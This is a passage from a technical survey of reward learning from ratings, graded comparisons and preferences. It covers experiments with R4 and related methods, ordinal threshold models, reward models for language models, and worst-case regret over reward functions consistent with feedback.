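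A change of rater has the same effect as a change of standard. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Adjusted for reviewer severity, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. If the lenient reviewer had scored only the March interviews and the strict one only the August interviews, the raw scores would have fallen by about 0.26. They could correct for severity because the reviewers' batches overlapped and they assumed that each reviewer's severity stayed constant.

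R4's option of adding a class at the top is a partial remedy, because the rater need not redefine "good". It does not help if the rater still raises the standard for the old labels without saying so. The simulated rater in the online experiments never raised its standards this way. It started with narrow classes and later merged some of them without adding new boundaries, so old and new ratings could not contradict each other.

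To address this, Ji and Chen compare scores only within windows of ten clips, about five seconds of feedback, and treat nearly equal scores as ties. R4 could likewise draw its trajectories from a short period. It would then not directly compare early clips with late ones, so, as with noisy comparisons, something would have to link the periods. When the clips exist before the rating starts, it is simpler to show them in random order, so that a rater's mood or strictness is unrelated to the quality of the clips.

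### Experiments with simulated raters

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL on three offline tasks. They trained an agent on the environment's reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stored its trajectories. A simulated rater sorted the trajectories into classes by their true returns. From the same ratings, they learned a reward function with each method's loss and trained a new agent on it, with five runs per method. The table gives the average true return at the end of training, and p-values for that return and for the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

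| Task | Classes | R4 | RbRL | p, final return | p, area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 4 | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the higher average on both measures in every task, but only three of the six differences are significant at the usual 0.05 level. Neither Reacher result would be significant at 0.03. Only the loss differed between the methods, so the advantage must come from the loss, but not necessarily from its completeness, because the losses also differ in how easy they are to minimise.

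The online experiments used six simulated robot tasks and added three preference-based methods, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. All methods got the same number of answers, which favours the preference-based methods because the rater watches two clips for each comparison. But a rating could carry far more information. On Walker-walk, the simulated rater began with 16 classes, so one rating could convey up to four bits, against one for a comparison.

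R4 also had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips, but these don't seem to explain its lead. R4 did about as well without them in two of three tasks, and the other methods did about the same or worse when given them.

Kharyal and colleagues report that, at a significance threshold of 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons per task, R4 learned faster than all the other methods in three tasks and had higher final returns in four. Their tables support the claim about faster learning only for Humanoid-stand. On Cheetah-run, for example, the p-value against PEBBLE is 0.027, which is above the threshold.

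The p-values for final returns are also doubtful. On Walker-walk, R4 reached 737 (standard deviation 173) and QPA reached 627 (standard deviation 199). The table gives a p-value of 0.005, but five runs per method with these figures would give about 0.4. Getting 0.005 would take about fifty results per method, so the test may have counted repeated evaluations of the same run as independent. The result for Humanoid-stand does not depend on the test, since R4 reached 537 and no other method exceeded about 30.

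### Good behaviour with a misordered reward

For three of the online tasks, Kharyal and colleagues measured how well each learned reward function ranked the trajectories from training. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the learned and true rewards rank all trajectories alike and −1 if the rankings are opposite.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
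| Walker-walk | 0.468 | 0.539 | 0.652 | 0.264 | 0.717 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.883 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.020 | 0.596 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.354 | 0.164 | 0.145 | −0.012 | 0.631 |

R4 has the best score in two tasks, but on Cheetah-run all three preference-based methods rank trajectories much better. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.596 means about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.883 means about 94%. Yet the agent trained with R4 reached a return of 748 on that task, while PEBBLE's agent reached 464. As with T-REX in Q\*bert, good performance did not require an accurate reward function.

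These scores do not contradict Theorem 1, because they include trajectories that nobody rated and pairs within the same class, and the theorem covers neither. They do not test it either. Testing minimality would require counting the misordered pairs among differently rated trajectories after training, which Kharyal and colleagues do not report. Completeness is harder to test, because each training run yields one reward function and completeness concerns all the others that the loss allows.

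### The noise test

To test robustness to errors, Kharyal and colleagues moved a chosen share of the ratings on the inverted double pendulum up or down by one class, with equal probability. They picked this task because R4 and RbRL reach similar returns there when the ratings have no errors. R4 with 80% of ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10% changed.

R4's success at an error rate of 80% agrees with the noise analysis's prediction, because the errors preserve the order of the classes' average ratings. Upward and downward errors cancel in the two middle classes, so their trajectories still average 1 and 2. Even if every error in the end classes moves the rating inward, those classes average 0.8 and 2.2. The test did not include errors that reverse the order of the averages, or a rater who grows stricter.

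### The human study

Eight people took part in the human study. Seven rated Reacher clips and six rated Hopper clips. They watched 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and could replay a clip or skip it if they were unsure. They chose their own scales, which they could extend along the way, and used a little over six classes on average. Kharyal and colleagues sampled 100 of each person's ratings per task, learned a reward function from them and trained an agent on it. They repeated the learning and training five times.

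| Task | R4, final return | RbRL, final return | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

The differences in learning speed were similarly clear, and simulated ratings gave only slightly better results than human ones. This is the best evidence that R4 tolerates ordinary human inconsistency, although the sample is small and nearly all the participants worked in computing. The printed test statistics also imply that Reacher had only five results per method, although seven raters should have given seven.

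The setup removed some of the difficulties raters face in practice. The instructions ranked the behaviours, from falling at once to several hops in a row. The clips were sampled at random from a finished training run, so changes in a rater's standards were less likely to coincide with improvements in behaviour. R4 learned from one person at a time, so it never had to reconcile two people's scales. Kharyal and colleagues state that participants found the task easy and low-stress, but the first three did not fill in the workload survey, and nobody judged clips by comparison instead of rating them, so the two workloads can't be compared.

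People often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same environment return. Some of these differences may be mistakes, and others may reflect a true reward that differs from the environment's, since the instructions for Reacher asked people to favour slow, controlled movement and time spent near the target. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, because no one rated the same clip twice. Having each person rate some clips twice would show how much of the difference comes from inconsistency.

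## Ratings from a noisy threshold model, and numerical scores

When a person gives different ratings to similar clips, R4 can at best average out the differences. A model of how ratings vary can instead use those differences to measure returns, much as the Bradley–Terry model uses inconsistent comparisons.

### The ordered logit model

The ordered logit, a standard statistical model for noisy ordered labels, places thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < … on the scale of returns, one for each class above the lowest. A trajectory τ gets a rating of k or higher with probability

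P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(τ) − θₖ])).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a threshold in place of the other trajectory's return. A trajectory whose return equals θₖ reaches class k half the time, and a larger β means a more reliable rater. The ordered probit model uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one.

Suppose that β = 1 in the small decision problem, and that the thresholds are θ₁ = 1 for neutral and θ₂ = 3 for good.

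| Outcome | Return | Bad | Neutral | Good | Neutral or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| B under r₁ | 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| B under r₂ | 3 | 12% | 38% | 50% | 88% |
| C | 4 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 95% |

If a trajectory reaches class k with frequency p, its log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)] = β[G(τ) − θₖ]. Subtracting the log-odds of A from those of B removes the threshold and leaves β[G(B) − G(A)]. The odds that A reaches neutral are 0.37 to 1. For B they are 1 to 1 under r₁ and 7.4 to 1 under r₂, which is 2.7 times as high as A's under r₁ and 20 times as high under r₂. In noisy comparisons, people prefer B to A with odds equal to these ratios, and their logarithms are again 1 and 3.

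The odds of reaching "good" give the same ratios, so the third class isn't needed to find m. It does help check the model, which must be wrong if the ratios differ between thresholds. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026) inverts response frequencies in the same way for ordered answers recorded repeatedly over time, and it also has to assume a known noise curve.

### Free and fixed thresholds

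A learner rarely knows where a rater's thresholds lie. Adding 10 to every return and to both thresholds leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the thresholds are unknown, unlimited ratings of whole trajectories therefore determine the returns only up to a shared additive constant, as unlimited noisy comparisons do. The remaining ambiguity in the reward function is the one in Theorem 3.9, which does not affect optimal policies in that environment.

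The constant does matter when people rate segments of equal length. If the thresholds are free, shifting them can offset a fixed bonus on every step, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the agent should prolong an episode or end it. Knox and colleagues found the same problem with comparisons.

Thresholds fixed from outside remove the shift. If the learner knows that β = 1 and θ₁ = 1, then B's frequency of 50% gives B's return directly, without any data about A or C:

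G(B) = θ₁ + (1/β) log[p / (1 − p)] = 1.

Knowing two thresholds also lets us recover β, because the log-odds of reaching neutral and of reaching good differ by β(θ₂ − θ₁). For B under r₁, these log-odds are 0 and −2 and the thresholds are 2 apart, so β is 1.

The thresholds have to refer to something whose return is known. If the correct thresholds are 1 and 3 and the designer sets them at 11 and 13, the model still fits the ratings perfectly, but every return it infers is 10 too high. To avoid this, the designer could tell raters that "neutral" means exactly as good as ending the episode at once, which has a return of zero. That fixes the level of the returns but not their scale, and an agent doesn't need the scale.

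### Where each kind of feedback is informative

Ratings compare each trajectory with the same thresholds, so they don't need a chain of compared pairs to link the trajectories. In the example from Kaufmann and colleagues, ratings could put the poems and programs on one scale if raters apply the same thresholds to both.

But ratings give little information about trajectories far from every threshold. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) notes that in an ordered probit with known thresholds, nearly every customer gives the same rating to an item far above or far below all the thresholds. Suppose two outcomes have returns of 8 and 10 and the highest threshold is 3. Raters call the worse one good 99.3% of the time and the better one 99.9% of the time, so it takes thousands of ratings to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, raters pick the better one 88% of the time,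 so a few dozen comparisons are enough.

This suggests using ratings to find the good trajectories and comparisons to order them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold. The method learns the threshold along with the scores. Here too, adding the same constant to the threshold and every score fits the data equally well, so a prior that favours values near zero fixes the constant. In simulations with a fixed budget, mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when accuracy about the top items mattered most and the method chose which of those items to compare as it went along.

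Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study the related problem of picking the best k items from a pool. With both kinds of feedback, one answer can affect the estimates of many items. For example, after people have preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, a rating of B also changes the estimates of the other three. Goldberger and Rudi also report that they made the mistake of valuing any reduction in uncertainty. This leads to collecting too many ratings, because ratings contain information about the average quality of the pool and comparisons don't. Knowing the average doesn't help to pick the best k, since a change in the average shifts all items equally.

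### Raters with their own thresholds

Psychometric models allow for raters who use labels differently, where one may call "good" what another calls "neutral". *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), for instance, gives each rater their own thresholds and discrimination parameter, which plays the role of β. In its data, raters differed in severity on the same item.

If each rater's thresholds are unknown, one person's rating of A and another's rating of B don't determine which is better, so the raters have to rate some of the same trajectories. If each rater's β is also unknown, sharing one trajectory may not be enough. Suppose one person rates A and B, another rates B and C, and the log-odds differ by 3 within each pair. These ratings fit r₁ if β is 3 for the person who rated A and 1 for the person who rated C, and they fit r₂ equally well if the two values are swapped.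 Having one person rate all three outcomes removes the ambiguity, because β cancels when m is computed from a single person's ratings.

Ratings carry some information about which item is better even when reviewers share no common scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two items assigned at random to two reviewers, one to each. Each reviewer would score the better item above the worse one, but their scales may otherwise be distorted in any way. One can still identify the better item more reliably than by guessing, by choosing the item with the higher score with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores. If the worse item scores higher under one assignment, the better item scores higher by a larger gap under the other, so over both assignments the choice is right more than half of the time. The advantage over guessing may be tiny.

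When raters' thresholds are unknown, ranking items accurately takes many raters, even if nobody makes mistakes. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that each rater has one hidden threshold and calls everything above it good. Each rater can therefore separate only items on different sides of their threshold, and a nearly perfect ranking of n items takes on the order of n² raters. If thresholds and items have the same distribution, the paper's formula gives a total rank error of about 2 for a hundred items rated by about 10,000 raters. Sorting a hundred items by error-free comparisons takes somewhat over 500 answers.

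Differences between raters' thresholds can also be indistinguishable from noise. If thresholds follow a logistic distribution across raters, the share of people who call a trajectory good matches the ordered logit formula even if nobody makes an error. Applying the same increasing function to the returns and all the thresholds would leave all these ratings unchanged, as Villemaud and colleagues note for their model. The inferred distances between returns therefore depend on the distribution the learner assumes for the thresholds.

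### Noise that differs between items

Some trajectories are harder to judge than others, so the noise can differ between comparisons. If it can differ freely, the cardinal information disappears. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a model in which people's attention varies between pairs, so each pair has its own β. Any reward function that gets the order right can then reproduce the choice frequencies exactly. In the small decision problem, r₂ explains the frequencies generated by r₁ if β is 1/3 for A against B, 3 for B against C and 1 for A against C. If people may also have a default answer for each pair, such as a habit of choosing the first option, even the order is lost, however much data of this kind we collect.

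A Gaussian reward model is less permissive, because it attaches the noise to items instead of pairs. Each item has a value drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s, and people prefer item 1 to item 2 with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and the subscripts refer to the items. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves, comparisons can't determine both means and variances, because this model has the trade-off between scale and noise described earlier as well as a free common shift.

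Neither of these affects m, but with only three outcomes, different values of m can fit the same frequencies. Suppose B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 94% of the time, and C beats A 99.8% of the time. Means of 0, 1.8 and 4 for A, B and C fit these frequencies if every standard deviation is 1. Means of 0, 2.2 and 4 also fit, with standard deviations of about 1.35, 1.08 and 0.42. The value of m is 0.45 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so the better action at even odds changes. With five or more outcomes, there are more frequencies than unknowns, which usually removes this ambiguity.

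The paper's remedy is to ask whether each item exceeds two fixed levels, τ₁ and τ₂, which it calls anchors. If an item passes them with frequencies q₁ and q₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals those frequencies. The model then implies two equations,

r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s z₁. Two judgements of an item therefore determine its r and s without comparing it to any other item.

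For example, let the anchors be 1 and 3. If an item passes the lower anchor 50% of the time and the upper one 2.3% of the time, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is −2, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it passes the upper anchor 16% of the time instead, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The upper anchor alone can't determine the mean and standard deviation, since a mean of −1 with a standard deviation of 2 also gives 2.3%.

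The theorem applies to known frequencies, but in the experiments each response had only one pair of labels. To produce the labels, the researchers scored the responses with external reward models or language-model judges and cut the scores at a low and a high quantile. The level and scale of the learned reward therefore come from the external scorer. The method outperformed its baselines on four datasets in which people disagreed, so such labels can be useful, but they are not independent evidence about what people want.

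Bias in the scorer can be hard to detect. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) asks whether one can measure the errors that a panel of judges shares with an "anchor", an external set of reference scores. Two judges and two anchors are enough if the scores are continuous and all the shared error has a single source, but no number of anchors is enough if every score is ordinal.

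### Graded comparisons

People can also report how much better one trajectory is than another. Such answers can separate r₁ from r₂ even if the rater makes no errors. Suppose a rater calls a difference of up to 2 "slightly better" and a larger one "much better". Under r₁, B is slightly better than A and C is much better than B, whereas under r₂, B is much better than A and C is slightly better than B. The learner doesn't need to know that the cutoff is 2, because the same rater always uses "much better" for larger differences than "slightly better". Two answers therefore show whether m is above or below one half, unless both differences get the same grade.

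*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models noisy answers of this kind by applying the ordered logit to the difference in reward. Its method learns the thresholds between grades along with the reward function. Earlier methods used numbers chosen by hand, such as a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 2 for "better".

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that if swapping the order of two responses reverses the answer, the thresholds must come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. Let s be the difference in reward and ζₖ the threshold for preferring the left-hand response by at least k grades. That preference has probability σ(s − ζₖ), where σ is the logistic function. After the swap, the difference is −s and the matching answer has probability σ(ζ₋ₖ + s). These probabilities are equal for every s only if ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ.

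According to Theorem 3.1, the loss has no minimiser if some reward function and thresholds put every training example in the right grade. The same is true of the logistic loss on error-free comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds and state that this ensures a finite solution. But the penalty doesn't limit differences in the outermost grades. Suppose the data contain only "C is much better than A" and "B is slightly better than A", with "much better" as the top grade. As C's return rises without limit and B's stays fixed, the loss keeps falling and m tends to zero.

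They trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of graded comparisons between language-model responses. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, sometimes by a small margin. It was clearly better at predicting grades, coming within one grade 72.5% of the time on held-out data, compared with 48.7% for the best older method with thresholds fitted afterwards. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks two responses wrongly, the difference in reward is on average 87% smaller than when a plain Bradley–Terry model does. This figure is hard to interpret because the two models need not use the same scale and the penalty favours small numbers in one of them.

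*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assigns each grade a fixed label between 0 and 1, for instance 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better". It gives these numbers a meaning by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Under r₁, 73% of people prefer B to A. On a scale with ties, the assumption holds if 46% of the answers are "better" and 54% are "same", since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

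The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, graded answers therefore lead to the same solutions as plain ones. With limited data, however, Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades make a model less prone to fitting noise. In their experiments, finer scales also gave higher accuracy, both on data like the training data and on other data.

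The assumption is hard to satisfy. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would agree. If annotators instead use it when about 60% would agree, a learner infers a reward difference of 1.10 when the true difference is 0.41. Learning the thresholds could correct this error, but it requires enough varied data and a correct noise curve.

### Exact returns and the scores people give

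The most informative label would be the return itself. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.7 that the exact returns of all whole trajectories from a starting state determine the reward function up to two changes: potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps. This is the same as the result for noisy comparisons, except that the shared constant k must be zero because a non-zero potential at the start would change the returns.

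Exact labels therefore reveal only the level of the returns beyond what unlimited noisy comparisons reveal. Unlimited noisy ratings determine the same returns as exact labels if β and the thresholds are known. In practice, though, one exact label replaces a great many noisy ratings.

If a person's score is an unknown increasing function of the return, it reveals only the order of the returns, however many decimal places it has. Averaging many noisy scores doesn't solve this. For example, suppose the reward function is r₂ and a strict rater with β = 1 requires a return of 5 for neutral and 7 for good. With the ratings coded as 0, 1 and 2, the average scores of A, B and C are 0.008, 0.137 and 0.316. A reward function that fits these averages puts B 42% of the way from A to C and ranks the risky action above the safe one, although the rater's own m is 0.75 and the safe action is better. An ordered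 logit model with free thresholds, fitted to the same ratings, would recover 0.75.

### Collecting ratings and preferences together

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response on five-point scales, and then stated which they preferred and how strongly. Three to five people judged most pairs.

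The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This probably overstates how well two separate studies would agree, because annotators gave both judgements in one sitting and Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair. Where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Those preferences order responses within a rating class, which the ratings do not. Conversely, some pairs with different ratings produced no overall preference. *Modeling Preferences* (2023), a statistical model for reviewers who both rank and rate, also allows a reviewer's ranking to contradict the same reviewer's ratings, which often happens. When rankings and ratings contradict each other, the consistent set is empty.

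Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight in the Bradley–Terry loss raised its score to 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on weighted preferences gave 93.7. These differences are modest. The benchmark also tests only the order of responses, so it doesn't measure whether either method recovers the gaps between rewards.

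*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings to direct preference optimisation. That method adjusts how much more likely the model makes one response than another, relative to the original model, rather than adjusting a reward. The logarithm of this relative likelihood, multiplied by a constant, acts as the difference in reward between the two responses. The paper uses the rating gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's, in two ways.

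Their algorithm RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the logistic loss. With unlimited data, the fitted reward difference equals the true difference plus that multiple of the rating gap. If the ratings are exact, this only rescales the reward. If their spacing is wrong, part of the error remains in the fitted reward. Suppose the true reward is r₁ but a judge scores A, B and C as 0, 2 and 4. If the multiple is 1, as in the main experiments, the fitted differences are 1 + 2 = 3 between A and B and 4 + 4 = 8 between A and C. Their ratio m is then 3/8 instead of the true 1/4.

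Their other algorithm, ML-RDPO, adds the squared error between the fitted difference and the rating gap, divided by twice an assumed variance. This gives the loss a minimum even when the comparisons contain no errors. If B beats A once and the rating gap is 1, then with the variance of 0.01 used in the experiments, the fitted difference is 1.003, so the ratings determine it almost entirely.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed. Known guarantees for comparisons alone get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows, because the size of a large reward gap can be estimated only from the rare comparisons in which the rater picks the worse option. The bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially with that range. It assumes that the gaps between ratings are normally distributed around the true reward gaps, which would not hold for the strict rater's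 scores above. The guarantee for RDPO is no worse in order of magnitude than the one for comparisons alone, but only if the weight on the ratings reflects their accuracy, which is usually unknown.

The experimental results are consistent with this. RDPO had the best result in three of six combinations of base model and benchmark. Swapping the scores of the two responses in up to 30% of the pairs reduced performance quickly when the algorithm relied heavily on ratings, but hardly at all when it gave them a smaller weight. ML-RDPO also beat ordinary direct preference optimisation when only half of the pairs had ratings.

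Viano and colleagues motivate their work by noting that a preference doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are poor. Their algorithms don't distinguish these cases either, because they use only the rating gap, which is the same for scores of 9 and 8 as for 2 and 1. They leave how to use the individual ratings as an open problem.

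## Choosing among the reward functions that remain

An agent needs a single reward function, so training has to return one of those that fit the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick one arbitrarily and then treat it as the true reward function. In several well-known methods, the optimiser determines which one is returned.

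### How training breaks ties

Penalties and starting points can both determine which reward function training selects among those that fit the data equally well. In the small decision problem, a penalty on large rewards moves B to the midpoint between A and C, while R4 without a penalty stays at r₁ if training starts there. The form of the network affects the selection just as much.

Suppose A, B and C pay 0, 1 and 2 coins, and the learner can represent only reward functions that multiply the number of coins by a weight. Every positive weight fits the ratings bad, neutral and good, and gives m = 1/2. If the designer replaces the number of coins with the logarithm of one plus that number, m is 0.63 and the safe action is better. If the designer uses the square instead, m is 1/4 and the risky action is better. All three learners fit the ratings perfectly, so the designer's choice of input determines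 how much risk the agent takes.

Learning features with a network involves the same kind of choice, but it is harder to see. Reward models for language models usually turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the representation, and compute a score from it, so two responses with the same representation get the same score. A reward model's excess cross-entropy loss is its loss above what perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies would give. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split this excess into an embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the representation erases, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

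In one example, a group of annotators prefers response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each two thirds of the time. A representation that merges responses 1 and 3 can only predict that each is preferred to the other half the time. A representation that separates all three can't match the frequencies either, because the score would have to fall by log 2 from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, while the changes must add up to zero. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the total loss is the same with either representation.

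Dong and colleagues argue that a richer representation can make the total worse, and in their experiments the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. This is presumably due to limited data or imperfect training. If a finer representation keeps all the old distinctions and the score can be any function of it, every old score can be reproduced, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. A single careful rater never produces a circle, and for that rater a finer representation can only improve the fit. But it may also enlarge the consistent set, so that the choice depends more on the tie-breakers.

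If the hypothesis class is too small to contain the true reward, the choice of loss matters too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting numerical scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose each response has one feature x, its true reward is x plus a constant that depends on the prompt, and the learner can represent only w·x. One prompt has responses with x = 0 and 1 and scores of 0 and 1. Another has responses with x = 2 and 3 and scores of −8 and −7. A least-squares fit to the scores gives a w of about −2.6, so the learned reward ranks the worse response higher for both prompts. Fitting the differences gives w = 1, which ranks both pairs correctly.

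Lee and colleagues prove that fitting differences removes this kind of error. For linear reward functions, however, fitting the scores directly can be more accurate when the prompt constants are small and the responses to each prompt have similar features, because the differences between such responses contain little information about the weights.

### Trajectories that nobody judged

Ratings constrain the rewards of unrated trajectories only through the hypothesis class. Suppose the agent can also reach a fourth outcome, D, which appears in no rated trajectory. If each outcome has its own free parameter, some reward functions consistent with the ratings assign D −1,000 and others assign it 1,000. A complete objective such as R4's excludes neither kind. Whether the agent seeks out D or avoids it then depends on the initial weights.

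With a more restrictive class of reward functions, the ratings can also determine how new trajectories rank. If the reward is linear in the features φ, each pair of trajectories with different ratings gives a difference vector, the better trajectory's features minus the worse one's. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, all weights consistent with the ratings rank a new trajectory τ′ above τ exactly when φ(τ′) − φ(τ) is a sum of these vectors with non-negative multipliers, not all zero.

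In the earlier example with two goods, four ratings put m, the value of a unit of the first good relative to the second, between 0.226 and 0.276. Three units of the first good are therefore worth between 0.68 and 0.83 units of the second, so one unit of the second is better than three of the first, although nobody rated those amounts. Four units of the first are worth between about 0.9 and 1.1 units of the second, so the ratings don't determine whether four of the first are better than one of the second. If some trajectories contain a third good, ratings of the first two give no information about its weight, however many ratings there are.

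### Small training errors and large losses

Errors on even a few badly covered cases can lead an agent to a much worse choice. Suppose r₁ is the true reward and D has a true return of −1, but the learned function gives D a return of 9 and is exact for the other outcomes. If one training example in 10,000 ends in D, the mean squared error is only 0.01, and the learned function misorders about one random pair in 5,000. But an agent that can choose D will choose it and get −1, when it could have expected 2.

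A short calculation relates the two kinds of error. Let E be the mean squared error and p(a) the share of the training data that comes from action a. Since p(a) times the squared error on a cannot exceed E, the error on a is at most √(E/p(a)). If a\* is the best action and â is the one with the highest learned reward, the agent's regret, meaning the expected return it loses by choosing â, is at most

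√(E/p(a\*)) + √(E/p(â)).

For D the second term is √(0.01/0.0001) = 10. If an action never appears in the data, there is no bound. Lee and colleagues prove a similar bound for prompts and responses, with the same limitation.

More data from the same source may not help. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, the average loss stays at 0.1 or more as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Under the same coverage assumptions, the loss of their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

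*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the principle. Suppose L(a) is a lower bound on the true reward r(a) of every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest bound. If a\* is the best action, the agent gets a reward of at least L(a\*), so it loses at most r(a\*) − L(a\*). Only a\* needs good coverage, because the agent no longer picks a worse action by overestimating its reward.

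Training a language model changes its responses, so the problem arises even if the original data were representative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a trained model may concentrate on responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to judge the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model every few updates and gives more weight to responses that the current language model favours. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot help with responses that the original model never produced.

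Another option is to optimise less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a critical point and then reduces it. The paper also derives a rule for stopping before that point.

A learned reward function can also fail when it is reused. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied what happens when a new agent is trained from scratch on a reward function that was learned alongside another agent (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*). The new agent may reach situations that the raters never saw when they judged the first agent. R4's offline experiments partly test this kind of reuse because they trained new agents on a finished reward function, but its online experiments don't test it.

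### Minimising the worst-case regret

Instead of picking one reward function and hoping, a learner can take the whole set into account. Lazzati and Metelli call the reward functions compatible with the feedback the feasible set. For error-free comparisons it is the consistent set with ties allowed. The learner then chooses an output x, such as a policy, and L(r, x) measures the loss from that choice if r is the true reward. The robust choice minimises

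max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

They call the resulting minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. It measures how much could go wrong if the feedback is insufficient, whereas Skalse and colleagues' condition f ≤ g shows only whether the feedback is sufficient.

In the small decision problem, we set A's return to 0 and C's to 1, so B's return, m, can lie anywhere between them. We use regret as the loss. At even odds, the safe action has an expected return of m and the risky one has an expected return of 1/2.

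| Choice | Regret if m = 0 | Regret if m = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each with probability one half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Regret is never larger for values of m in between than at the ends. Mixing the two actions therefore halves the worst-case regret to 0.25, although this is an average over the agent's random choice. The comparison requires a fixed reward scale, since otherwise multiplying the rewards could make any regret arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1.

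If further feedback limits m to an interval from l to u that contains 1/2, the best mixture takes the safe action with probability (u − 1/2)/(u − l). Its worst-case regret is

(1/2 − l)(u − 1/2)/(u − l).

If m could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, the agent should choose the safe action 83% of the time, which keeps its regret to at most 0.083. If the interval excludes 1/2, one action is certainly better, so the worst-case regret is zero.

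An even mixture can be a poor choice when the possible losses are unequal. In one example, one feasible reward function gives two actions rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 1 − Δ and 1, with Δ small. Lazzati and Metelli recommend an even mixture of the two actions, but this risks a regret of 0.5, while always taking the first action risks only Δ. The best mixture takes the second action with probability Δ/(1 + Δ), which lowers the worst-case regret slightly, to Δ/(1 + Δ).

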